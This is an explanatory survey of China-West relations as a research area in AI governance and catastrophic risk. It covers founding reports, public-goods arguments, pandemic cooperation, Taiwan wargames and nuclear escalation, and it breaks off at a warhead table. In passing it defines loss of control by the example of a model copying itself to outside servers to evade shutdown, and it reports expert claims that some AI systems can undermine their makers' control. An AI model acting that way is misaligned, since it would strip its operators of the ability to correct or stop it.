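# China-West relations as a research area in catastrophic risk and AI governance

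## What the research area covers and how it began

Research on China-West relations and catastrophic risk is a small field that draws on international relations, China studies and the study of advanced AI. Researchers study which features of the relationship between China and Western states raise or lower the chance of a global catastrophe. A tariff on soybeans, for example, matters to them only if it affects that chance, as it might if the dispute led the two sides' militaries to stop talking. McMahon-Cole's *Great Power Coordination* (2022), a profile of the subject for students choosing a thesis topic, starts from the claim that no country can deal with engineered pathogens, powerful AI or nuclear war alone. Researchers therefore need to learn how several powers see these dangers, what incentives and institutions each has, and where they might agree.

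### Basic terms

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, such as nuclear war between the United States and China. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of catastrophe without being a catastrophe itself. Hostility between great powers is the standard example, and most of the field's work is about risk factors of this sort.

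AI governance means the laws, institutions, norms and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. For example, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to undergo security assessments and file their algorithms with the state, according to *China-related AI safety and governance* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In *AI Governance* (2018), Dafoe distinguished the subject from AI safety, which covers the technical question of how to build systems that do what people want.

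Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so models drop out of the category as better ones appear. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 was a frontier model in 2019, when the company held back the full version for fear of misuse, but it no longer is. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, in practice large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. A clear case would be a model that copied itself to outside servers and kept running after its developer tried to shut it down.

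Superintelligence has had two meanings since September 2026, so readers of American documents need to check the date. Researchers use the word for AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, such as a system that outdid the best human teams at physics, diplomacy and war planning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI"; the text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*), so the official term covers even a spam filter. Statutes and older documents keep the old words for now. The official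 meaning may change again, since Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose China puts AI into its air defences because it fears a surprise attack. American planners cannot see inside the system, so they assume the worst about it and hurry their own programme along, and Chinese planners then do the same. Militaries do tend to judge each other by the worst case, a habit that CSET's *Great powers must talk to each other about AI* gives as a reason for bringing AI safety into the strategic dialogues that Washington already holds with Beijing and Moscow. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.)

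Dialogues of that kind, between governments, are called track one. Track two means unofficial talks between experts, and track 1.5 mixes officials with experts. At a track-two dialogue on AI safety in Shanghai in 2025, leading Chinese AI scientists and their foreign counterparts agreed that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' control.

People in the field also use "coordination" and "cooperation" loosely, often as synonyms. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) defines the terms more precisely. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals in parallel, they collaborate when they pursue those goals jointly, and cooperation covers both. The Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI, which ministers from 27 nations and the EU signed, counts as coordination under these definitions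 because it set up no joint work. The distinction matters because rivals can coordinate without giving each other access to anything.

### Western and Chinese actors

"The West" here mainly means the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI companies. The United States and China together accounted for over 40% of world GDP in 2019, according to figures cited by 80,000 Hours.

The United Kingdom comes next, largely because of DeepMind, which is now part of Google. *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a 2018 guide from 80,000 Hours, ranked China behind both the US and the UK in developing and shaping transformative AI, but added that Britain was a contender only because DeepMind happened to have its headquarters in London. The European Union matters mainly for its regulation. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*,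 a 2026 comment from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes the EU's AI rules as among the most demanding in the world, often with a loss of speed. How much the UK and the EU matter to China-West relations depends on whether British laboratories and European rules change what American and Chinese developers do, which is an open question.

The Western organisations outside government that appear repeatedly in this field are the American think tanks CSET, the Center for a New American Security, the Carnegie Endowment and Brookings, and the British research centres the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

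On the Chinese side a reader will keep meeting these bodies:

- The leadership of the Communist Party has the last word. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, made the point about military AI, where the army and the civilian bureaucracies often disagree and the central Party apparatus decides.
- The State Council, the cabinet, issued the national AI development plan of July 2017.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts official diplomacy, including diplomacy about AI.
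- The Ministry of Science and Technology runs research policy and has set up an expert committee on AI governance.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services, generative AI among them.
- The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy.
- State-linked think tanks advise all of the above. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology answers to the industry ministry. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, whose members are mostly retired officials, has at its head Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

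The research area also covers companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek, and university laboratories. Ding wrote his report partly to dissuade Western readers from treating all these actors as a single one called "China".

### How the field began

The AI plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017 drew Western attention to the subject. It set a target of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) for the core AI industry's output by 2030. The previous year, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Two professors who advised on the plan described AlphaGo's mastery of Go as a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. Three founding texts of the research area appeared within about a year of the plan.

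The earliest publication was a career guide from February 2018, Todd and Tse's *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*. It was written for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out by evidence and reason how to do the most good. Todd and Tse asked what the movement needed to know about China and how many people that would take. The guide, which 80,000 Hours has since retitled and edited, covers AI, biorisk, foreign policy and factory farming, the last of which later writers in the field mostly dropped. Todd and Tse estimated that the movement needed at least ten people within a few years, each with three or more years of relevant study or of living in China. Their suggested split adds up to only nine: four on AI, two on biorisk, two on foreign relations and one on something else.

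Todd and Tse wanted these people to build a small number of strong connections with Chinese experts, because they thought knowledge was scarcer than money. They did not want them to spread effective altruism in China. They argued that a bad first impression is hard to undo and that a group the government blacklists may never recover. Early translations had already gone wrong. One translation of "existential risk" was very close to the Chinese title of a computer game.

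The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published Ding's report in March 2018. Working from his own translations of Chinese policy texts, Ding examined where the 2017 plan came from, how it was meant to work, how capable China was in AI, and what the consequences would be for safety, security, the economy and social control. He challenged a common belief on each of these topics, including the belief that China was winning an AI arms race. To test that belief, he built an index of a country's share of world AI capability from four equally weighted drivers (hardware, data, research and the commercial sector). China scored 17 and the United States scored 33.

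China led only on data, which Ding measured by the number of mobile phone users, and some Chinese executives held that data would outweigh everything else. So he worked out how heavily one would have to weight data for the two countries to draw level. With his component scores the condition is

20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6,

where *w* is the weight on data relative to each other driver, the left side is China's total and the right side America's. That gives a *w* of about 5.2. Ding's own wording was "over four times", so if anything he undersold the point. He called the index a first cut, and its inputs are far too old to tell anyone about the present balance. The more durable part was the method of stating a claim about China precisely enough to check it.

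Ding also looked at whether anyone in China was discussing AI safety. Contact with the West was limited. Of more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, one worked at a Chinese institution. Yet a book from Tencent's research institute had discussed the conference's principles in detail and called for "strong regulations", while other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk. He concluded that China had a real debate about AI safety but no consensus.

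Version 1.0 of Dafoe's research agenda appeared in August 2018. It covers AI in general, and China is one part of it. Dafoe led the governance group at the same Oxford institute, and the group then had almost a dozen people, according to 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. The agenda lists four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI: robust totalitarianism, great-power war, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and a slow erosion of values under competition. At least two of these depend on relations between states. War does by definition, and Dafoe thought misaligned systems were much more likely if laboratories and countries were racing.

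From there he drew up questions. Are races more dangerous when the leader's margin is small? What kind of event could set one off? When would rivals agree to hold back? On the last he offered six conjectures. Agreement is likelier when:

1. both sides see a strong interest in it;
2. they otherwise trust each other;
3. they concur on what compliance would consist of;
4. each can quickly verify what the other does;
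5. being cheated would cost little;
6. the temptation to cheat is weak.

Dafoe rated AI poorly on the last four, though he thought technical work might improve verification and reduce the harm from being cheated. He was more hopeful about the first two. He was hopeful about trust because China and the West then had a fairly cooperative relationship by the standards of past arms races. That judgement is now the most dated in the document, as 80,000 Hours describes the current period as a challenging one for US-China relations, in AI and elsewhere. Without that trust, mutual fear of disaster is the main factor on Dafoe's list that favours a deal.

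These authors knew one another. Ding thanked Dafoe, Brian Tse and Elsa Kania for comments, and Dafoe thanked Tse. In a 2019 talk Tse, by then a policy affiliate of the Oxford institute, sorted the possible areas of China-West coordination into accidents, misuse and racing. He put much of his hope in people outside government. One precedent he cited was FIRST, an international body that shares information about computer security incidents. It was formed after an early computer worm, and at the time of the talk it listed ten American and eight Chinese members.

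National-security researchers approached the subject from American strategy, which by 2019 treated China and Russia as rivals. That year, Andrew Imbrie and Kania published *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* at CSET, asking which measures on AI safety and security could be feasible and useful for the United States, China and Russia. Their main concern was that militaries would rush unreliable systems into service and cause unintended escalation. But they noted that helping a competitor make its AI safer may also make that AI more dependable, and so let the competitor field better weapons sooner, a drawback that is easy to miss if one thinks only about the world as a whole. They did not claim to know whether the benefits outweigh this drawback, and said that separate study was needed of how much each country's concern for reliability governs what it deploys.

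That difference in starting point has persisted. Dafoe addressed his agenda to people who prioritize extreme risks, whoever bears them, whereas a security think tank has to answer officials who want to keep an advantage. 80,000 Hours draws the same contrast when describing where people can do this research.

80,000 Hours first published its career review on 9 February 2022 (80,000 Hours, 2022). It is narrower than the 2018 guide, covering only AI, and assesses whether working on AI safety and governance in China, or on understanding between Chinese and Western actors, is a good use of a career. Later updates added a list of Chinese think tanks as of 2026 and Chinese developments up to 2025, including an official governance framework that lists loss of human control among the dangers. The review rates the path "sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit, a weaker endorsement than the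 2018 guide's "recommended".

The review also contains the best-known estimate of the field's size, about 100 people working full time on China-West coordination on AI as of 2021. 80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full time on AI governance and that fewer than a tenth of them worked on this. The only count behind the second guess covered GovAI and the Partnership on AI, where 3 of 60 staff and affiliates (5%) worked on China-related topics. That share would put the total nearer 50 than 100.

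## The argument for studying China-West relations

A field of 50 or 100 people is too small only if its work is worth doing. The usual case for the work borrows from economics and has four steps:

1. Safety from global catastrophe is a global public good.
2. A state that takes precautions pays their whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, so states left to themselves take too few.
3. The United States and China hold most of the AI capability that could cause or prevent a catastrophe.
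4. How much safety the world gets therefore depends heavily on how these two states deal with each other.

80,000 Hours makes roughly this argument, and its first step predates the field. *X risks are a tragedies of the commons*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that markets may undersupply reductions in existential risk because such reductions are global public goods.

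### Who pays for safety and who benefits

A public good has two properties: one party's use of it leaves no less for others, and nobody can shut others out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives ocean fish stocks as an example of a good that use depletes, and satellite networks as an example of one that others can be shut out of. A low risk of world war has both properties of a public good, and so does a low risk that somebody's AI system escapes control.

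Much of what produces that low risk has neither property. Chips, money and skilled staff are scarce, and those who have them can withhold them. Governments may also keep safety tools private to protect a technological lead, especially if the tools also make AI more capable. Other safety work is easier to share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, compares it to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange even though they compete. So the first step of the argument holds for low risk itself but for only some of the means of achieving it. Working out which means rivals can share is a research task, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies verification methods and shared protocols as areas that may suit them.

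The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, gives the standard argument about costs and benefits. If one country pays for safer laboratories or stronger controls on frontier AI, every country benefits, so each has reason to hope that another will pay. This argument predicts that countries will spend too little on safety, but it doesn't show how much a self-interested state would still spend.

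Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* estimates what the United States would gain by spending under $400 billion over ten years on measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. It assumes that these measures would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as at least 5 billion deaths, by 0.1 percentage points. In a world of fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years.

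Americans are only about 4% of the people the package would protect, yet the benefit to them alone exceeds its cost. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for actors in this position, who gain by supplying a public good even if nobody else contributes. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may sometimes be in the same position on AI safety.

This is a problem for the argument, because if the US government fails to fund safety measures that would pay for themselves, something other than free-riding must be holding it back. The Australian Treasury lecture suggests several possible causes: voters do not notice disasters that never happen, future people have no vote, and nobody can measure the odds well. Better relations with China would fix none of these. Coordination matters more for expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that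 costs $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is too much for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition that splits the cost.

With AI, however, much of what a country gives up by being cautious is not money. A vaccine stockpile costs America the same whatever China does, but America loses more by delaying the release of a powerful model if China does not delay too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may face a trade-off between safety and capability, especially when they think others are not taking comparable measures. In models of racing, such as the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players who count only their own losses deploy earlier than is best for the world as a whole.

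The claim that two states, China and the United States, hold most of the capability is roughly right for AI, though "most" is vague. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, calls them the two leading powers by most measures, but this doesn't show how large their combined share is. On Ding's 2018 index, their scores added up to 50 out of 100, with the United States accounting for two-thirds of that total. The capability also belongs largely to companies, so an understanding between the two governments would achieve little unless each can make its own companies comply.

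The step from the relationship to the supply of safety is the one I would expect a sceptic to attack.

Rival states have sometimes worked together to provide a public good. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958 and donated vaccine, the United States provided money and staff, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites past cooperation between states with fundamental disagreements as a reason for hope, and notes that the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023.

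But if hostile states can cooperate once they see a shared interest, good relations may matter less than good evidence of the danger. And if the problem is that nobody knows how to control a very capable AI system, friendlier relations help only by giving researchers more time to find out. The reply is that smallpox eradication did not require either side to give up a military advantage, whereas caution about AI might, in which case each side would need either to trust the other or to have a way to check on it.

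### Weakest links and risks that add up

People often add that the world is only as safe as its least careful actor. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) formalized this idea as the weakest-link rule, under which the supply of a public good equals the smallest contribution. A sea wall around an island, for example, protects only as well as its lowest stretch. Economists had previously assumed that the supply was the sum of all contributions. The paper also described a best-shot rule, under which the supply equals the largest contribution, as when one country deflects an asteroid and saves everybody. AI looks like a weakest-link case because one uncontrolled system, built anywhere, could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

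Taken literally, the claim understates the total risk. Suppose that over some period one country's AI has a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe and another's has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that neither causes one is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The total risk is therefore 14.5%, compared with 10% if only the least careful actor counted.

| How the risks combine | Total | After halving the 10% risk | After halving the 5% risk |
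|---|---|---|---|
| Only the riskier country counts (weakest link) | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Independent risks | 14.5% | 9.75% | 12.25% |
| Only the safer country counts (best shot) | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |

Work on the safer country is worthless under the weakest-link rule but well worth doing if the two countries' risks are independent. In the independent case, halving the 10% risk lowers the world's risk more than halving the 5% risk, mainly because it removes more percentage points. Removing one percentage point from the riskier country's risk lowers the world's risk by 0.95 points, and removing one from the safer country's lowers it by 0.90. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on where a point is easiest to remove, which for an American legislator may well be at home.

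The two countries' risks are unlikely to be independent, because their developers use similar methods and could share the same flaws. If the safer country fails only when the riskier one does, the total drops to 10%, the weakest-link figure. If the two never fail in the same period, the total is 15%. The total always lies within that range, so the choice of model matters less here than the 5% and 10% inputs, whose true values nobody knows. Shulman and Thornley apply the formula for independent risks to different kinds of catastrophe, combining 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war into a total of 17% over a century.

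The arithmetic also does not show which country is riskier. The country in front may be the first to build something it cannot control, however careful it is, though Western readers may assume that China is the greater risk. The percentages may also change in response to one another. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories offset part of any added safety by racing faster.

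Where the weakest-link rule does apply, a player who shirks also spoils the result for himself, so he gains less from free-riding. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in the laboratory that people free-ride least under this rule and most under the best-shot rule. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which groups had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it lay. The uncertainty did particular harm under the weakest-link rule, because nobody could make up for one low contributor. Non-binding pledges helped, and helped most under that same rule. This mildly supports making declarations that nobody can enforce, though the players had far less to gain from breaking a pledge than a government might.

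### Pandemics as a second case

The United States and China matter less as a pair in biology, because dangerous capabilities are more widespread. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, researchers made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered, in roughly six months and for about $100,000. Containing an outbreak depends largely on the country that does it worst (a weakest-link problem), while inventing a vaccine depends more on the most successful effort (a best-shot problem). US-China relations matter mostly for containment, since an outbreak that one country conceals can reach the other within days.

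The United States and China once cooperated fairly closely on disease. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expanded its work in China and helped train Chinese field epidemiologists. When a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in 2013, Chinese scientists promptly published its genetic sequences. A year later, both countries sent teams to fight Ebola in West Africa.

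The decline began before Covid-19. The New York Times reported in August 2018 that China had withheld H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC had cut its Beijing staff from about 47 to about 14 since early 2017. Covid-19 then led to open disputes over how early China had shared what it knew and whether the virus came from a laboratory.

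Official ties have weakened further since. In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement but confined it to basic research. President Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In May 2025 he ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more harmful or transmissible) in China and other "countries of concern". That same month WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States. Both countries still belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection body. Talks about AI could offer another chance to cooperate on biological risks, because China's 2025 AI governance framework, as 80,000 Hours notes, acknowledges that AI could increase the misuse of biological weapons.

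This history gives the argument some support. As relations worsened, the two countries shared less of what each needed for early warning. But nobody can show that thirty more CDC staff in Beijing would have learned of the Wuhan outbreak sooner, and the pandemic damaged relations at least as much as bad relations hampered the response. Much biosecurity work can also go ahead without China's cooperation. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. By that estimate, cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year to Americans alone.

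### How few people do this work

The case for adding researchers depends on the area being neglected as well as important, since an additional researcher should achieve more where few people are working. The evidence for neglect is an 80,000 Hours estimate that about 100 people were working in the area in 2021, but the basis for that estimate is weak.

80,000 Hours found that three of the 60 people it counted worked on China, but all 60 came from two Western organisations, so they were not a random sample. Even a random sample with that result would fit a true share anywhere from about 1% to 14%, or between 10 and 140 people in a field of 1,000. The count also included anyone working on China-related topics, not just people trying to improve coordination.

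Such a sample can miss many people. The 2025 paper by Blomquist and colleagues has 16 authors from a dozen organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Carnegie Endowment and the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, and no author lists an affiliation with either of the two organisations in the count. 80,000 Hours added material to its review as recently as 2026 but kept the 2021 figure. That figure supports "dozens or low hundreds" for 2021 but cannot show whether the work is still as neglected.

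### Objections and replies

A few dozen more China researchers could be useful even though governments and universities already employ many, because most of them study questions other than catastrophic risk and AI governance. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, searched the 2024 contents of six leading Chinese foreign-affairs journals for work on the global crisis that China's State Council had described in a 2023 document. He found only a few articles, and they dealt with it to a limited extent. He also notes that the document's official English version calls the survival of civilisation an "existential issue", where the Chinese adjective means only "actual" or "realistic", so readers who don't know Chinese could draw mistaken conclusions from the translation.

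Six journals in one year are a small sample, and they leave out Western scholarship and technical work on AI. Still, there is a gap in what each side reads. According to 80,000 Hours, Ding has observed that Chinese outlets quickly translate Western coverage of AI, while much less is translated in the other direction. Researchers in this field can rely on existing China scholarship for most of what they need and focus on the questions it doesn't address.

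A second worry is that outsiders cannot influence great-power politics. Wong describes a panel on Capitol Hill on 29 April 2026, at which Senator Bernie Sanders brought together two prominent Chinese academics and two American colleagues to discuss runaway AI. About two weeks later, after a summit in Beijing, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on AI guardrails. The timing is not evidence that the panel influenced the summit, and Sanders does not advise Trump.

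It is easier to defend the more modest claim that governments need something specific to discuss if they decide to talk, and that outsiders can prepare it in advance. Wong proposes a track-1.5 committee that would keep a shared list of warning signs in AI models, such as power-seeking. Such work is useful only if governments want an agreement and would not have reached one without help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which studies when competing firms would slow down without government intervention, suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. 80,000 Hours expects the typical person on this career path to have little impact.

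The objection that attention to China crowds out domestic regulation is stronger. Blomquist and colleagues point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety rules all began locally or nationally and became international later. For example, the United States tightened its nuclear regulation after the Three Mile Island accident, and the improvements were eventually incorporated into international standards. They also warn that treating safety as everyone's responsibility can let the leading developers and states avoid accountability. The objection gains further support if domestic and foreign risks are independent, because removing a percentage point of risk at home then reduces total risk about as much as removing one abroad, and a legislature can act at home without a rival's consent.

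China-West relations are hard to separate from domestic AI regulation. Opponents of Western regulation often argue that China would not show the same restraint, and researchers need to find out whether that is true. Domestic rules are also easier to defend when China has comparable ones.

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that attempts to steer American AI development through middle powers are failing, and cites the repeated delays in enforcing the EU's AI Act. If he is right, working through Brussels would achieve less than its regulatory ambitions suggest. But a state with little influence over the leading AI powers can still add to the risk. Ten more countries, each with an independent risk of 1%, would raise the 14.5% in the example to 22.7%. The United States and China could reduce some of that risk together, and Wong suggests that they start by jointly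 tracking dangerous AI agents developed by malicious groups outside either government.

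## How a US-China war could become a global catastrophe

The most direct danger in bad US-China relations is war, but most wars, even between strong states, fall far short of a global catastrophe. A US-China war would have to pass through several steps to become one:

1. A dispute, most likely over Taiwan, leads to an armed clash.
2. The clash grows into a large conventional war.
3. One side attacks forces that the other also needs for nuclear missions, or faces a defeat its leaders think they cannot survive.
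4. One side uses a nuclear weapon.
5. The exchange grows until it damages climate, food supplies and institutions far from the fighting.

The chance of the whole sequence is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step given the ones before it. Suppose war has a 20% chance, nuclear use a 20% chance if there is war, and a very large exchange a 25% chance if there is nuclear use. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that catastrophe can be much less likely than war.

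### Taiwan as the likeliest starting point

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people. China claims it and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells it weapons but has no treaty obligation to defend it, and American presidents have mostly left open whether they would.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists three main military options for China against Taiwan: an amphibious invasion, missile and air strikes, and a blockade. It also says China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) judged in March 2026 that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification, although many commentators have treated 2027 as an invasion date. This judgement about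 China's intentions is compatible with the Defense Department's report, which describes the ability China expects to have by then. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the Pentagon thinks China's leaders remain uncertain whether their forces could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States.

The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, objects that the public intelligence judgement covers only invasion. This is fair because a blockade would be easier to start than an invasion and would leave Washington to decide whether to break it. In late December 2025, China simulated a blockade of Taiwan's main ports in live-fire exercises, with nearly 90 aircraft and about 30 ships on the first day, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026).

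A clash might also begin with Japan, a US treaty ally. In November 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi said a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, a designation that can give Japanese forces a legal basis to act. US intelligence agencies expect China to respond with more patrols around the disputed Senkaku Islands, which would raise the risk of an accident.

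Officers who can reach each other quickly have a better chance of containing an accident, but military contacts tend to stop when relations sour. In November 2024 China's military rejected a meeting request from the US defence secretary, and late that year it ignored a call request from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The US Department of Defense thinks China uses such contacts to reward or punish American behaviour, which would make the contacts most likely to fail in a crisis.

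### Whether chips protect Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, including nearly all of Nvidia's leading AI chips. Its exact share depends on how "advanced" is defined. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated that Taiwan had 92% of manufacturing capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2019. In a 2024 study, they estimated its share at 69% in 2022, with South Korea holding the rest, and projected that it would fall to 47% by 2032 as new American factories open.

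The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea that Taiwan's chip industry is a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. In theory, China would hesitate to wreck factories that its own economy depends on, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend them.

There is only weak evidence that Taiwan's chip industry affects whether China would attack. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in the 1950s, decades before Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC, was founded in 1987, so the dispute doesn't depend on chips. American intelligence agencies expect Beijing to weigh its military's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention. Their list, which isn't meant to be complete, doesn't include chips. Limits on chip sales to China also reduce what it would lose in a war. China couldn't expect to capture a working industry either, because the factories rely on Dutch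 machines, Japanese materials and engineers who might leave.

The effect on the United States is more plausible but may fade as chip production moves there. Chips are also only part of the economic cost of a war over Taiwan, which Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 at about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output. Fear of the other losses could deter China even if Taiwan made no chips. China has not invaded, but the military risks alone might explain that, so nobody can isolate the effect of the chips.

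### What wargames found

The best-known public study of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is *The First Battle of the Next War*, which Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham published in January 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They played a wargame of a 2026 invasion twenty-four times, varying assumptions such as how soon American forces joined in and whether those forces could fight from Japan. Each turn covered three and a half days, and the rules drew on weapons data and past landings such as Normandy and Okinawa.

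In most runs China failed to conquer Taiwan, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships, typically including two American aircraft carriers, and hundreds of aircraft. China won when Taiwan fought alone. The designers chose which assumptions to vary and how often, so the share of runs that China lost is not the probability that it would lose a war. The more useful result is a list of conditions for a successful defence: Taiwan's army holds out, the United States intervenes directly and early, Japan allows the use of its bases, and American bombers carry enough long-range anti-ship missiles.

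The game left out nuclear weapons. It also took the decision to invade as given and stopped after about a month of fighting, so it could not show how the war would end. But the three authors warned American planners not to count on striking the Chinese mainland, since a president might forbid it for fear of escalation.

The follow-up, *Confronting Armageddon* (December 2024), addressed the 2023 study's main gap by running 15 games in which both sides could use nuclear weapons. The pressure to use them was greatest when China's invasion was failing and the players representing China feared for Communist Party rule. Some of the games ended in a general nuclear exchange. This makes the 2023 results much less reassuring, because a defeated invasion, which counted as success in that study, created the most nuclear danger in the later games. *Confronting Armageddon* concluded that the United States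 should offer China a face-saving way out even while winning.

*Lights Out?* (2025), from the same team, covers 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Energy was Taiwan's weakest point, because it imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks of natural gas. Escalation was hard to contain in these games too. We can't infer from any of these games what China's leaders would do, since players risk nothing and may be bolder than real leaders, or may misjudge what those leaders fear.

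### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

Some missiles and aircraft, such as China's DF-26 missile, can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the problem this creates, which specialists call entanglement. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to destroy DF-26 launchers because the missiles threaten ships and bases. Chinese commanders might mistake this for an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces, and use their nuclear weapons before they lost them. American officers could also misread a Chinese attack, because they cannot tell which kind of warhead a DF-26 in flight is carrying.

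China added DF-26 launchers in 2025. The Pentagon thinks China is seeking nuclear warheads with a yield below 10 kilotons, less than the Hiroshima bomb's, and that the DF-26 would be well suited to delivering them. A Chinese leader might regard using such a weapon as a limited warning, but an American president might not see it that way.

China's developing early-warning system could reduce this danger or add to it. According to *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. China could then fire back before the incoming missiles landed. This ability makes a surprise attack less tempting and lets Chinese leaders worry less about losing their weapons, but firing back that quickly would leave them only minutes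 to recognise a false alarm.

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. American planners doubt that China would keep this promise if it were losing a war, and nobody can test this in advance. The closest recent case is the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments deliberately kept the conflict conventional. This shows that a strike on forces with both conventional and nuclear roles doesn't automatically lead to nuclear use. But that conflict lasted four days and didn't threaten either government's survival, whereas a failed invasion of Taiwan might threaten the Chinese Communist Party's.

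### Nuclear arsenals and China's build-up

SIPRI estimates that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The table uses SIPRI's figures for China and the Federation of American Scientists' estimates for the other two, as given in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*.

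| | Military stockpile | On missiles or at bomber bases |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | about 1,800 |
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,800 |
| China | about 620 | up to 34 |

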